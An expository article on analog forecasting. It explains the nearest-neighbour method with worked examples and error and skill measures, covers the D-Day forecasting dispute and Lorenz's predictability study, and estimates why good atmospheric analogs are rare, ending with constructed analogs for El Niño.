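# Analog forecasting: predicting from similar past states, and how uncertain the predictions are

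## What is analog forecasting, and how is one forecast made?

Analog forecasting uses recorded past states of a system that resemble its present state to predict what it will do next. To predict tomorrow's temperature, a forecaster searches an archive for days whose weather resembled today's and averages the temperatures from the day after each one. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology defines analogs as two observed states of the atmosphere that are very close by some measure, and also applies the word to the states of computer models. Weather forecasters used the method before they had computers, and ecologists adopted a version of it around 1990. Researchers now apply it to quantities such as sea surface temperature, fish stocks and the solar wind.

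Analog forecasting needs data but no equations for the causes of change, whereas in numerical weather prediction a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, describe the analog approach as using the past as "a full-scale model of the system". Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, point out that a record taken from nature contains none of the errors that a wrong equation would introduce, but that it has to cover the system's possible conditions densely. A partial sample is often enough to fit the parameters of an equation.

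### The steps

A state is the set of numbers that describes a system at one moment. It may hold temperatures at thousands of points on a map or a single count of fish. The library is the record of past states, each with what followed it. With these in hand, a forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Describe the present state in the same variables that the library holds.
2. Choose a distance, meaning a rule that turns any two states into one number, which is small when the states are alike.
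3. Compute the distance from the present state to every eligible state in the library.
4. Keep the k closest states. These are the analogs, which statisticians call nearest neighbors.
5. Read off the outcome of each analog, that is, what the system did after it at the lead time of interest (one day later for a one-day forecast, six months later for a six-month forecast).
6. Average the outcomes, either equally or with more weight on the closer analogs.

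Write y₁, y₂, … yₖ for the outcomes and w₁, w₂, … wₖ for the weights. The forecast is then

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1.

Equal averaging sets every weight to 1/k. If k is 1, the forecast is simply whatever followed the single best match.

Not every past state is eligible in step 3. Yesterday usually resembles today only because little has had time to change, so Cecconi and colleagues exclude states close in time to the present. Meteorologists usually look for analogs only at the same time of year. A state is also ineligible if its outcome has yet to happen. Testing the method on past data creates another problem, which Edwards, Rogers and Holt (2024) found while writing their own software for fisheries work and describe in *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches*. Their states consist of several consecutive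 values, so a state recorded just after the target date can contain the value being predicted. On one time step of a simulated salmon series, their program predicted 0.84 and an established package predicted 1.37, because the package had used such a state as a neighbor.

The library of past states can come from a climate model instead of observations. *Skillful climate forecasts of the tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean using model-analogs*, a summary from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes a search through a very long model run, because observational records are short and seldom contain a close match.

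### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number, and today it is 5.0. Let the distance d be the absolute difference from 5.0. The three closest past values are 5.1, 4.8 and 5.3, and one step later they had become 5.7, 6.1 and 5.2.

| Past value | Distance d | Outcome | Equal weight | exp(−d/d_min) | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
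| 5.3 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.333 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The equal average is (5.7 + 6.1 + 5.2) / 3 = 5.67.

Edwards and colleagues weight analogs by distance using exp(−d/d_min), where d is the distance to an analog and d_min is the distance to the closest one. The closest analog's raw weight is therefore always exp(−1), or 0.368. The three raw weights add up to 0.553, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the last column, which add up to one. The forecast is 0.665 × 5.7 + 0.245 × 6.1 + 0.090 × 5.2 = 5.75. This is higher than the equally weighted average because 5.3, the poorest match, had the lowest outcome and now counts for 9 percent instead of a third.

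Some studies weight the neighbors differently. *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries*, a study of mosquito numbers, divides by the neighbors' mean distance instead of the smallest. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (2026) weights each neighbor by 1/d². Both rules give 5.73 here. Changing k affects the forecast more. The closest analog alone gives 5.7, and the closest two, equally weighted, give 5.9.

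Another method averages the changes instead of the outcomes. The three past values changed by +0.6, +1.3 and −0.1, an average of +0.6, so the forecast is 5.0 + 0.6 = 5.6. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with averaging the outcomes. It also covers a third method, which fits a weighted straight-line regression from the analogs to their outcomes and takes the forecast from that line.

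### What the forecaster has to choose

The forecaster has to choose the variables, the distance, k and the weights. McDermott and Wikle (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting*, note that many earlier methods left such settings to the user or fixed them by simple rules of thumb.

Which past states count as similar depends on the variables being compared. Zhao and Giannakis give the example of sea surface temperature in the North Pacific, where two maps of the surface may look alike while the deeper ocean and the air above differ. The two states will then develop differently. One remedy is to compare short histories instead of snapshots by adding earlier values to the state, forming an embedding vector.

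Common measures of the distance between two maps include the root-mean-square difference and the correlation, and any of them can give some places more weight than others. To forecast monthly summer temperatures in the Midwestern United States, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, matched conditions over the whole globe, over the Midwest alone, and with a map of weights learned by a neural network. They trained the network to use the weighted difference between two starting maps to predict how far apart the two situations would be later, so it learned to give more weight to regions where an early mismatch leads to a later one. The learned weights gave better forecasts than either of the simpler methods.

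The choice of k involves a tradeoff that statisticians know well. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, a 2025 monograph, splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the part of the outcome that no forecast from the chosen variables could capture. Variance measures how much the forecast would change if the library were a different random sample. Bias is the systematic error that remains after averaging the forecasts over all such libraries. Averaging more outcomes cancels more of their noise. If the noise in each outcome is independent and has variance σ², the noise in the average of k outcomes has variance σ²/k, so going from one analog to four cuts it to a quarter. But each additional analog is farther from the present state than the ones before it, so its outcome may reflect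 different conditions, which adds bias. If k equals the size of the library, the forecast is always the average of all outcomes on record.

Averaging several neighbors can give less bias than using the single closest match, contrary to the textbook version of this tradeoff. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) showed that this can happen when the present state is new, as it nearly always is in forecasting. The closest match is then not exact, and the average of several neighbors on different sides of the present state can be closer to it than any one of them. In the worked example, 5.1 is 0.1 away from today's value, while the average of 5.1 and 4.8 is 4.95, only 0.05 away. In Curth's simulation, with 100 past cases and five variables, raising k from 1 to 10 reduced both bias and variance. Averaging has a bias of its own when the system responds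 nonlinearly, which limits the advantage.

No formula gives the best k for real data, and forecasters mostly choose it by testing different values on held-out cases. For the Midwestern temperatures, three of the four scores that Landsberg and colleagues computed were best with 50 analogs, and the fourth was best with 100. Their library came from 19 climate simulations, each 251 years long. Ecologists, who may have only a few dozen years of records, usually set k to one more than the number of values in the state.

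Weighting analogs by distance makes the choice of k less critical, because distant analogs contribute little to the forecast. Zhao and Giannakis found that weighted groups of analogs had significantly higher skill than the single best analog, both in a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere and in the North Pacific part of a full climate model.

### Why similar states stay similar, and then part

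Analog forecasting rests on an idea that Cecconi and colleagues trace to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell: "from like antecedents follow like consequents." A system almost never repeats a state exactly, so the forecaster relies on past states that are close to the current one. Such close matches exist because many systems settle onto an attractor, a limited set of states that they keep coming close to. Even on an attractor, close matches become rare when the system has many degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to describe its state.

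Once the forecaster has a match, chaos limits how long it stays useful. In a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially. If the analog differs from the present state by δ₀, the difference after time T is roughly

δ(T) ≈ δ₀ · exp(λT),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast neighboring states separate. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the analog remains useful for a time of about (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

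The length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the closeness of the match. If differences between the two states double every two days, a match ten times closer adds between six and seven days, and a match a hundred times closer adds about thirteen. In systems without chaos, the differences grow more slowly, so a good match usually stays useful for longer.

Platzer and colleagues tracked this divergence in the three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a standard test case for chaos. They compared a true trajectory with its tenth and hundredth closest analogs, both taken from a version of the model with one parameter lowered by ten percent. The tenth analog stayed near the true trajectory throughout, but the hundredth had drifted too far by about time 0.7 in the model's units.

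Their analysis splits an analog's error into two parts. The first comes from the initial mismatch between the analog and the current state, which the local dynamics stretch or shrink over time. A closer match reduces this part. The second comes from any difference between the rules that govern the library and those that govern the real system, caused for example by a shifted climate or an imperfect simulation. To leading order, this part is the same for every analog, so finding a closer match cannot remove it.

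### How forecasters score the results

Suppose the value that follows today's 5.0 is 5.9. The weighted forecast of 5.75 misses by 0.15, and the equal average of 5.67 misses by 0.23. One case is little evidence of which method is better, so forecasters average the errors over many forecasts. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses. The mean squared error averages their squares, so large misses count more.

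Correlation measures whether forecasts and observations rise and fall together. Ecologists usually report the ordinary correlation coefficient, while meteorologists often use the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from the long-term average. Forecasts that are always twice the true value have a perfect correlation but a large error. The correlation also depends on which quantity is compared. Edwards and colleagues predicted the year-to-year change in their simulated salmon population with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation fell to 0.54 when they converted the same predictions into population sizes.

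None of these numbers means much without a reference. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, reserves the word skill for accuracy relative to some simple reference forecast. The usual references are persistence, which predicts no change, and climatology, which predicts the long-term average. Landsberg and colleagues use the formula

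skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of climatology),

so that 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average, and a negative score is worse. If the long-term average in the worked example were 5.4, climatology would have missed by 0.5, persistence by 0.9, and the weighted analog forecast would have a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. On this scale, and for mean absolute error, their learned weights raised skill over the simpler baselines by 17 percent on simulated data and by 51 percent on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model.

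Which reference is harder to beat depends on the lead time. Persistence is strong over short periods, when little changes. At long lead times, its errors level off 41 percent above those of climatology, according to a guide from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Climatology's error is the size of the coming departure from average, while persistence's error is the difference between the current departure and the coming one. The two departures are unrelated by then, so their difference is typically √2, or 1.41, times as large as the coming departure alone.

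### A single number or a distribution

The 5.75 in the worked example is a point forecast, a single value. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible value. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* that a point forecast or an interval can summarize a predictive distribution. The distribution cannot be recovered from the point forecast, since a reader who has only the 5.75 cannot tell whether 7 is unlikely or quite possible. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare for more than the expected case, such as a health authority planning hospital beds or an engineer concerned with floods.

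According to the survey, a good predictive distribution is calibrated and sharp. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast 30 percent chance of rain. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, forecasting a 30 percent chance every day is calibrated but of very little use.

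The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes both into account. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be y or less, and let H be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y − x))² dy,

and lower is better. A point forecast fits into the same scheme as a distribution that puts all its probability on one value. The score then reduces to the absolute error, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, uses this fact to rank point and probabilistic forecasts side by side.

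Platzer and colleagues treat the analogs' outcomes and weights as a distribution from the start. In the worked example, this distribution puts 67 percent on 5.7, 24 percent on 6.1 and 9 percent on 5.2, and its mean is 5.75, the same as the point forecast. If the observed value is 5.9, the distribution's CRPS is 0.13, against 0.15 for the point forecast. Traditional analog forecasters reported only the mean, and McDermott and Wikle knew of no earlier method based on embedding vectors that used a probability model to estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

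## Why did weather forecasters take up the method, and why did it fail for daily forecasts?

Until the First World War, according to Cecconi and colleagues, weather forecasters relied largely on experience and on their memory of similar past patterns. Around 1920 the British meteorologist Ernest Gold produced a written record of such patterns, the Index of Weather Maps, which sorted old charts into categories. Lewis Fry Richardson described how the London office used it in the preface to *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). Observing stations telegraphed their readings, and the head office entered them on a large map. The forecaster then used the index to find earlier maps that resembled the new one, and supposed that the atmosphere would do again what it had done before.

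Richardson saw that the method was appealing because it involved "no troublesome calculation", and so no errors of theory or arithmetic. A forecaster could use the atmosphere's past as "a full-scale working model of its present self" without understanding how it worked. The alternative was to solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, as the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes had proposed in 1904. Richardson tried this by hand. NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* recounts that he spent several months on a six-hour forecast for an area near Munich, and that some of the changes he predicted could never occur on Earth.

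Richardson still thought map matching had poor prospects, and he argued by comparison with astronomy. The Nautical Almanac, the tables that give navigators the positions of the sun, moon and planets, is extremely accurate, yet its compilers do not search for an earlier night when the sky looked the same. A particular arrangement of stars, planets and satellites never occurs twice. Richardson saw no reason to expect a weather map to repeat exactly either, and he observed that approximate repetition did not last many days. Three days ahead was then about the limit for forecasts in the British Isles.

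### Krick and the D-Day forecast

The most famous forecast linked to the method is the one for D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy on June 6, 1944. Three pairs of forecasters advised General Eisenhower's headquarters, one each from the American air force, the Royal Navy and the British Meteorological Office. According to Fleming (2004), *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*, the American pair, Irving Krick and Ben Holzman of the California Institute of Technology, was the one that used analogs. By 1944 many meteorologists were skeptical of the method.

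The tides and the moon left four possible dates, June 5, 6, 19 and 20. Hogben wrote in his 1994 recollections that the forecasters put the odds against suitable weather on any one of them at 13 to one. The teams disagreed about how far ahead anyone could forecast. The Meteorological Office promised forecasts one day ahead, perhaps two, and the American air force promised up to five.

On the evening of Saturday, June 3, the Americans favored a landing on Monday, June 5, because they expected high pressure near the Azores to hold. The two British teams opposed it. Overnight, new observations showed a stormy front heading for the Channel, the Americans conceded, and Eisenhower postponed the landing by a day. On Sunday evening the Americans and the Navy recommended Tuesday, while the Meteorological Office hesitated. The storm arrived on Monday, about when expected, and on Tuesday conditions were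 barely tolerable.

The dispute over credit began almost at once. In a popular 1954 book, Krick wrote that the British had foreseen no acceptable weather, while the Americans, using analogs, had foreseen a "possible" opening. An official history of the American weather service adopted much of this account in 1970. Petterssen replied in his memoirs that Krick had left out the postponement, and that the American forecast for June 5 would have led to disaster. At a meeting in 1984, Krick still maintained that a landing on June 5 could have succeeded. Another participant reminded him that winds in the Channel had reached force six to seven that day, and that force four was enough to swamp the landing craft.

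Krick was clearly wrong about June 5, but the rest of the record is less clear. Petterssen was also a participant, and by Hogben's account he disliked the two Californians and argued with them interminably. For *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, Persson reviewed transcripts of the telephone conferences and archived German weather analyses. He concluded that the analog method may have done neither as well as its adherents claimed nor as badly as its critics alleged. According to the American Meteorological Society, which published the study, the analogs correctly indicated that the winds aloft would change from a mainly west-to-east flow to one with large north-south swings, but the forecast drawn from them was too optimistic. None of the teams foresaw how the lull would come about. They expected a ridge of fair weather between two storms, but the ridge never formed, and the departing storm lingered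 and left a partial clearing behind it.

A single forecast is weak evidence about any method, and the teams' decisions mixed analogs with map analysis and hunches. According to Hogben, the teams' five-day forecasts in May 1944, before the landing, were "terrible", while 18 two-day forecasts of suitable weather were substantially correct. He does not separate the results by team or technique, so they are evidence about five-day forecasting in general more than about analogs. His account of June bears directly on analogs, because when the weather changed, the forecasters could find no analog for it in their records.

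Krick sold forecasts commercially after the war. The Los Angeles Times' *He Keeps Predicting, Come Hail, High Water* reports that at 78 he still took credit for the D-Day forecast and claimed to be the only meteorologist who could make reliable predictions for dates years ahead.

### Equations take over

Electronic computers removed the obstacle that had stopped Richardson. After the war, the mathematician John von Neumann started a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to build a computer much more powerful than the first generation. He made weather forecasting, under the meteorologist Jule Charney, one of its three applications. The project's first computed forecasts, around 1950, used a barotropic model, which drastically simplifies the atmosphere by treating it, in effect, as a single layer. The results were surprisingly good. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a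 history of the period, describes them as the first demonstration that computers could predict the weather by solving equations. Tribbia (2017), in *Historical Review*, dates routine numerical weather prediction in the United States to 1956 at the latest.

In the MIT master's thesis *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, Dockery (1972) wrote that forecasts had improved significantly over the previous two decades, largely because of computers. The main gain was in predicting the position and strength of storms a day or two ahead, and success fell off sharply after that.

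Numerical forecasting has an advantage over analog forecasting because it begins from today's atmosphere, as well as instruments can measure it. An analog forecast begins from a similar past day, so any difference between the two days is an error from the start. The size of this error depends on how good the available matches are, which no one had measured systematically until Edward Lorenz did in the 1960s.

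### Lorenz measures predictability with analogs

Lorenz wanted to know how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with excellent equations, rather than to make forecasts himself. That limit depends on how fast a small error in the starting state grows. The usual way to measure this growth was to run a computer model twice from slightly different starting states and see how fast the runs diverged. In 1966 Charney and colleagues reported from such experiments that small errors double in about five days, and put the limit of useful forecasts at about two weeks. The objection was that such experiments may measure how predictable the model is rather than how predictable the atmosphere is. Models of the time also left out everything smaller than the spacing of their grid points, so they could not show how errors at small scales spread to larger ones.

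Lorenz used analogs to run the same experiment on the real atmosphere. If two recorded states are alike, one can be treated as the other plus a small error, and the record shows how the difference grew afterwards. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 review, lists this as one of three approaches Lorenz compared. The others were the computer models and a simplified set of 21 equations whose coefficients he estimated from observed wind energy.

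Lorenz published his analog study, *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues*, in 1969. He used twice-daily data for the Northern Hemisphere from 1963 through 1967. The data gave the heights at which air pressure falls to 850, 500 and 200 millibars, roughly 1.5, 5.5 and 12 kilometers up, at 1,003 grid points. Ideally, two similar states would also match in wind, temperature, water vapor and cloud, and even in sea surface temperature and snow cover. Lorenz used heights because he had them, and because wind and temperature are closely related to them at the scale of the grid. He measured the difference between two states by the root-mean-square difference in height, combined over the three levels.

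Lorenz compared states from different years that fell within a month of the same date, which gave more than 400,000 pairs. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones." Dockery, whose thesis Lorenz supervised, reported that even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference in the sample. Dockery also reported that differences between the closest pairs grew by nearly ten percent a day, doubling in about eight days.

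Eight days was not the answer Lorenz needed, because it applied to large differences. Two states cannot go on diverging forever. Once they are no more alike than two states picked at random, the difference stops growing, and it slows down well before that. Lorenz corrected for this with what he called a quadratic hypothesis. In its simplest form, the growth rate of an error E is

growth rate = a · (1 − E/E_max),

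where E_max is the level at which errors stop growing and a is the rate for very small errors. Fitting it to the data gave a doubling time of about 2.5 days for very small errors. The two doubling times are consistent with what he found about the matches. A doubling time of 2.5 days means a rate of 0.277 per day, and one of eight days means 0.087. The formula gives the slower rate when E is 69 percent of E_max, and Lorenz's closest pairs did indeed differ by more than half the average.

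The figure of 2.5 days is the less well supported of the two because it describes errors far smaller than any that Lorenz observed, and so rests on the hypothesis, as the 2024 review points out. It also matters more, because if errors double every 2.5 days instead of every five, halving the errors in today's observations extends a useful forecast by only 2.5 days. Errors grow even faster in small weather systems. A separate study that Lorenz published the same year estimated that errors in thunderstorms double within minutes.

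Dockery repeated the analysis on a laboratory model of the atmosphere, a rotating pan of water with a warm rim and a cold center, in which waves and jets form much like those in the upper air. Allan Faller, who directed the experiments at the University of Maryland, supplied photographs of tracers on the water surface. Dockery turned about a hundred of them into velocity maps, giving nearly 5,000 pairs. The differences between the closest pairs doubled in 6.6 of the experiment's "days". Under the quadratic hypothesis, small errors would double in 1.7 "days", which was not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5. Dockery also found many mediocre matches and no good ones. He made more pairs by rotating the maps against one another, which the symmetry of the pan allows, but still found no good matches.

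Lorenz also expected the difference between good analogs to grow faster, relative to its initial size, than the difference between mediocre ones, but his record was too short to check. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, tested this on wind speeds recorded 25,000 times a second in a French wind tunnel. They described each state by a few successive speeds, searched a library of about ten million states, and followed the 50 closest analogs for each of two million later states. As Lorenz expected, the closest analogs diverged fastest relative to their initial difference. The error first grew exponentially, then more slowly as a power of time, and finally leveled off. At long lead times it no longer depended on how good the match had been.

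Their explanation complicates the use of mediocre analogs to measure error growth. The rare, intense events in turbulence turned up more often among the poor matches, and the exponential growth of errors was slower in these events than in ordinary states. The measured growth rate was therefore lower partly because of which states the poor matches contained. If the same happens in the atmosphere, growth rates from Lorenz's pairs depend on the kinds of weather in those pairs as well as on the size of the initial difference.

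Lorenz used this procedure to measure error growth and issued no forecasts. He treated neither state of a pair as the present, so a 1967 map could serve as the "past" match for one from 1963. He needed only a supply of reasonably similar pairs from any dates, whereas a forecaster needs a good match for the current weather every day. Platzer and Chapron accordingly describe the study as a proxy for predictability, and Cecconi and colleagues note that Lorenz himself strongly favored forecasting from equations. He expected analog forecasting to fail because the recorded history of the atmosphere would probably contain no truly good analogs.

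Two unrelated states differ on average by about 1.41 times climatology's typical error, the ratio that persistence reaches at long lead times. The closest of his 400,000 pairs differed by at least half that much, so an analog forecast made from it would start with at least about 0.7 times climatology's error. If the error grew by ten percent a day, the forecast would be no better than climatology after three or four days, and on an ordinary day the best match would be worse. Averaging several analogs would reduce the error, mainly by pulling the forecast toward the long-term average.

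A longer record would have helped very little. Lorenz estimated that it would take 140 years of data to find a pair of atmospheric states that differed by only half as much as the average pair. When Dockery wrote, upper-air records went back little more than 25 years. Clemente-Harding's *A Beginners Introduction to the Analog Ensemble Technique* gives 140 years as the time needed for good analogs, but such a pair would still be a mediocre match.

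### Why good matches are so rare

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that certain systems whose motion stays within a limited range return arbitrarily close to almost any state they have been in, infinitely many times. The atmosphere is not exactly such a system, but a similar result holds on an attractor. Good analogs of today's weather will therefore turn up eventually, and the question is how long that takes.

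A result known as Kac's lemma gives the average wait. If a system spends a fraction p of its time within some distance of the present state, and the record holds one state every Δt, then on average

waiting time = Δt / p.

If one weather map in a thousand matches today's closely enough, a forecaster would have to search about a thousand maps, on average, to find a match. The probability p of a match shrinks very quickly as the match gets closer. Cecconi and colleagues show that, for a small distance ε, p is proportional to ε^D, where D is the dimension of the attractor, which measures the effective number of degrees of freedom. Finding a match twice as close therefore takes about 2^D times as much data.

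They demonstrated this with Lorenz's simple chaotic model from 1996, in which a ring of variables represents the weather around a circle of latitude. D was 3.1 with 21 variables and 6.6 with 20. D normally rises with the number of variables, and the reversal here comes from the settings they chose. In a record of ten million states, the 21-variable version had matches within a ten-thousandth of the attractor's size, while the 20-variable version had none closer than about a hundredth. Finding a match twice as close takes about nine times as much data with 21 variables and nearly a hundred times as much with 20.

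Both versions were chaotic, so chaos cannot explain the difference. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the number of effective degrees of freedom limits prediction from past data more than chaos does. Tides, for example, have few effective degrees of freedom, and forecasters predict them well from past records.

Huug van den Dool turned this into a calculation for the atmosphere in 1994, in *Searching for Analogues, How Long Must We Wait?* Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, restate his argument. Let α be the chance that two independent states agree, within some tolerance, in one degree of freedom. If the N degrees of freedom are independent, the chance that the states agree in all of them is α^N. The chance that none of L independent past states matches is then (1 − α^N)^L. To be 95 percent sure of at least one match, the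 library must satisfy

L > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α^N) ≈ 3 / α^N.

Suppose α is 0.1. If the values in each degree of freedom follow a bell curve, two maps must then agree to within about 0.18 standard deviations in each one to match. One map in a thousand matches in three degrees of freedom, and one in 10³⁰ matches in 30. The table gives the number of maps needed for a 95 percent chance of a match at this tolerance and at half of it, where α is 0.05.

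| Degrees of freedom | Chance that one map matches (α = 0.1) | Maps needed | Maps needed at half the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 30 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁹ |

Van den Dool estimated that finding two observed flows that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take a library of about 10³⁰ years. The universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. The exponent depends heavily on the tolerance and on N, as the last column of the table shows, so the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Even so, it would have to be too high by more than 25 orders of magnitude for actual records to be long enough to contain a good match.

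The formula also shows that, for maps with 30 degrees of freedom, a library of realistic size (10,000 independent maps) is likely to contain a match only if α is at least about 0.76. That means allowing differences of up to 1.7 standard deviations in each degree of freedom, more than the 1.4 by which two random maps typically differ. This tolerance excludes only the worst mismatches. Pairs that meet it differ on average by about 60 percent as much as random pairs, in line with Lorenz's closest pairs.

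Recording the weather more often does not solve the problem, because L is the number of independent states, and two maps drawn six hours apart are nearly the same. Measuring more variables makes the problem worse if they add degrees of freedom. Leaving out relevant variables does not solve it either, and *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a US government article on El Niño, lists this among the reasons analogs fail.

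### How far away the nearest analogs are

Catherine Nicolis showed in 1998 that waiting times for a good match vary widely around their average and differ strongly from one part of the attractor to another. Some states therefore need a much larger library than others before a good match appears, so a single average for the whole atmosphere can mislead.

Forecasters also seldom have the option of waiting. They have a library of fixed size and usually take a few dozen analogs from it, so they need to know how far away those analogs will be. Platzer and colleagues worked this out in their 2021 paper. The number of past states within distance r of the present one follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean L·r^d. Here d is the dimension of the attractor near the present state, and the distance is on a scale where 1 covers essentially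 all states. The average distance to the k-th closest analog is then approximately

r_k ≈ (k / L)^(1/d).

In a library of 10,000 independent states, if d is 2, the closest analog lies at a distance of about 0.009 on average and the tenth closest at about 0.03, roughly three and a half times as far. If d is 30, the closest lies at about 0.72 and the tenth closest at about 0.79, only 10 percent farther. Averaging many analogs in 30 dimensions therefore makes the matches only slightly worse, because even the closest is a poor match.

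The distances also vary less in many dimensions. In d dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance to the kth-closest analog is roughly 1/(d·√k) of the average distance. For the tenth analog, that is 16 percent in two dimensions and 1 percent in 30. A forecaster who searches a high-dimensional library is therefore very unlikely to find an unusually close match by luck. Platzer and colleagues checked these results on Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963 and on reconstructed winds over northwestern France.

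The same formula gives the amount by which a forecaster has to simplify the state before searching. Suppose a library of L states can provide one analog within a given distance in up to 10 dimensions. To get K analogs within that distance, the number of dimensions has to be multiplied by 1 − ln K / ln L. For 30 analogs from a library of 10,000 states, the factor is 0.63, which leaves about six dimensions. Forecasters now usually reduce the dimension before they search. Van den Dool suggested this in 1994, by matching small areas or only two or three large-scale patterns, or by combining several past maps into an artificial analog that resembles the present more closely than any real one.

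## Where do weather and climate forecasters still use analogs?

Forecasters now use analogs mainly for outlooks from a month to several years ahead, and to add local detail to coarse computer forecasts and simulations. By the late 1980s they had almost stopped using analogs for short-range weather forecasts. Van den Dool writes in the *Conclusion* of his book on short-term climate prediction that numerical models have been much better than linear methods at short range since about 1965.

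A match for a whole hemisphere might take 10³⁰ years to appear, so forecasters match a smaller area, combine several poor matches into a better one, or search simulations far longer than any observed record.

### Matching a small area

In 1989, Van den Dool tried to forecast the height of the 500-millibar surface at a single point 12 hours ahead by looking for past maps that resembled the present one within about 900 kilometers of that point. A circle of that size covers about 1 percent of the Northern Hemisphere, so two maps have to agree in far fewer degrees of freedom than they would across the whole hemisphere. The rest of the map matters less at such a short lead time, because a weather system outside the circle would have to move faster than 75 kilometers an hour to reach the center within 12 hours.

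He made 3,000 winter forecasts for a point over West Virginia. To beat persistence, an analog's heights had to be within about 40 meters of the present ones, and a 15-year library almost always contained one that close. The average difference was 33 meters, and a few percent of the pairs differed by no more than the error in the observations. Lorenz had found no comparably close matches among maps of the whole hemisphere.

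Averaging the five closest analogs gave a root-mean-square error of 52 meters and an anomaly correlation of 0.95. The correlation for the change in height over the 12 hours was 0.77. This is the stricter test, because much of a height anomaly carries over from one half-day to the next.

He then forecast a map about 2,000 kilometers on a side by repeating the search at each of 25 grid points. The matches came from different past dates at different points, but the combined map looked realistic. He extended the forecasts to 24 hours by searching for matches to the 12-hour forecast maps, and their margin over persistence grew. Persistence is easy to beat, however, so these results show that small-area analogs have some skill, but not that they could compete with numerical models.

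### Building a match from several past states

A forecaster who has no close match can build one. Van den Dool's constructed analog is a weighted sum of past maps, each expressed as departures from the long-term average. If x is the present state and x₁ … xₙ are the past ones, the forecaster uses least squares to find weights that make the sum as close as possible to x:

x ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ.

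The forecast applies the same weights to the outcomes:

forecast = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ.

Unlike the weights in ordinary analog forecasting, these can be negative, in which case a past year contributes its mirror image.

Suppose the state consists of two sea temperatures, and today the Pacific is 1.0 degree above average and the Atlantic 0.2 above. In one past year, both oceans were 0.6 above average. In another, the Pacific was 0.4 below and the Atlantic 0.4 above. Neither year resembles today, but subtracting the second year's values from the first's gives today's values. If the Pacific was 0.7 above average six months after the first state and 0.5 below six months after the second, the forecast for the Pacific six months from now is 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2 degrees above average.

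The US Climate Prediction Center, where van den Dool worked, used the method to forecast El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns around the world. *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST* describes his forecast, made with data through May 1997, of the average sea temperature in Niño 3.4, a region of the east-central Pacific. He summarized global sea temperatures over the four preceding seasons by their five leading patterns of variation, and found weights for 40 past years that best reproduced them.

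The year ending in May 1973, when an El Niño was giving way to a cold event, received by far the largest weight, and that weight was negative. The largest positive weights went to 1990 and 1989. The method forecast a peak of about 1.1°C above average toward the end of 1997. The ocean had already reached roughly that level when van den Dool wrote, and he warned that the forecast might be too conservative. The 1997–98 El Niño became one of the strongest on record. One forecast is little evidence of the method's skill, which he rated over past decades as competitive with that of other statistical and physical methods.

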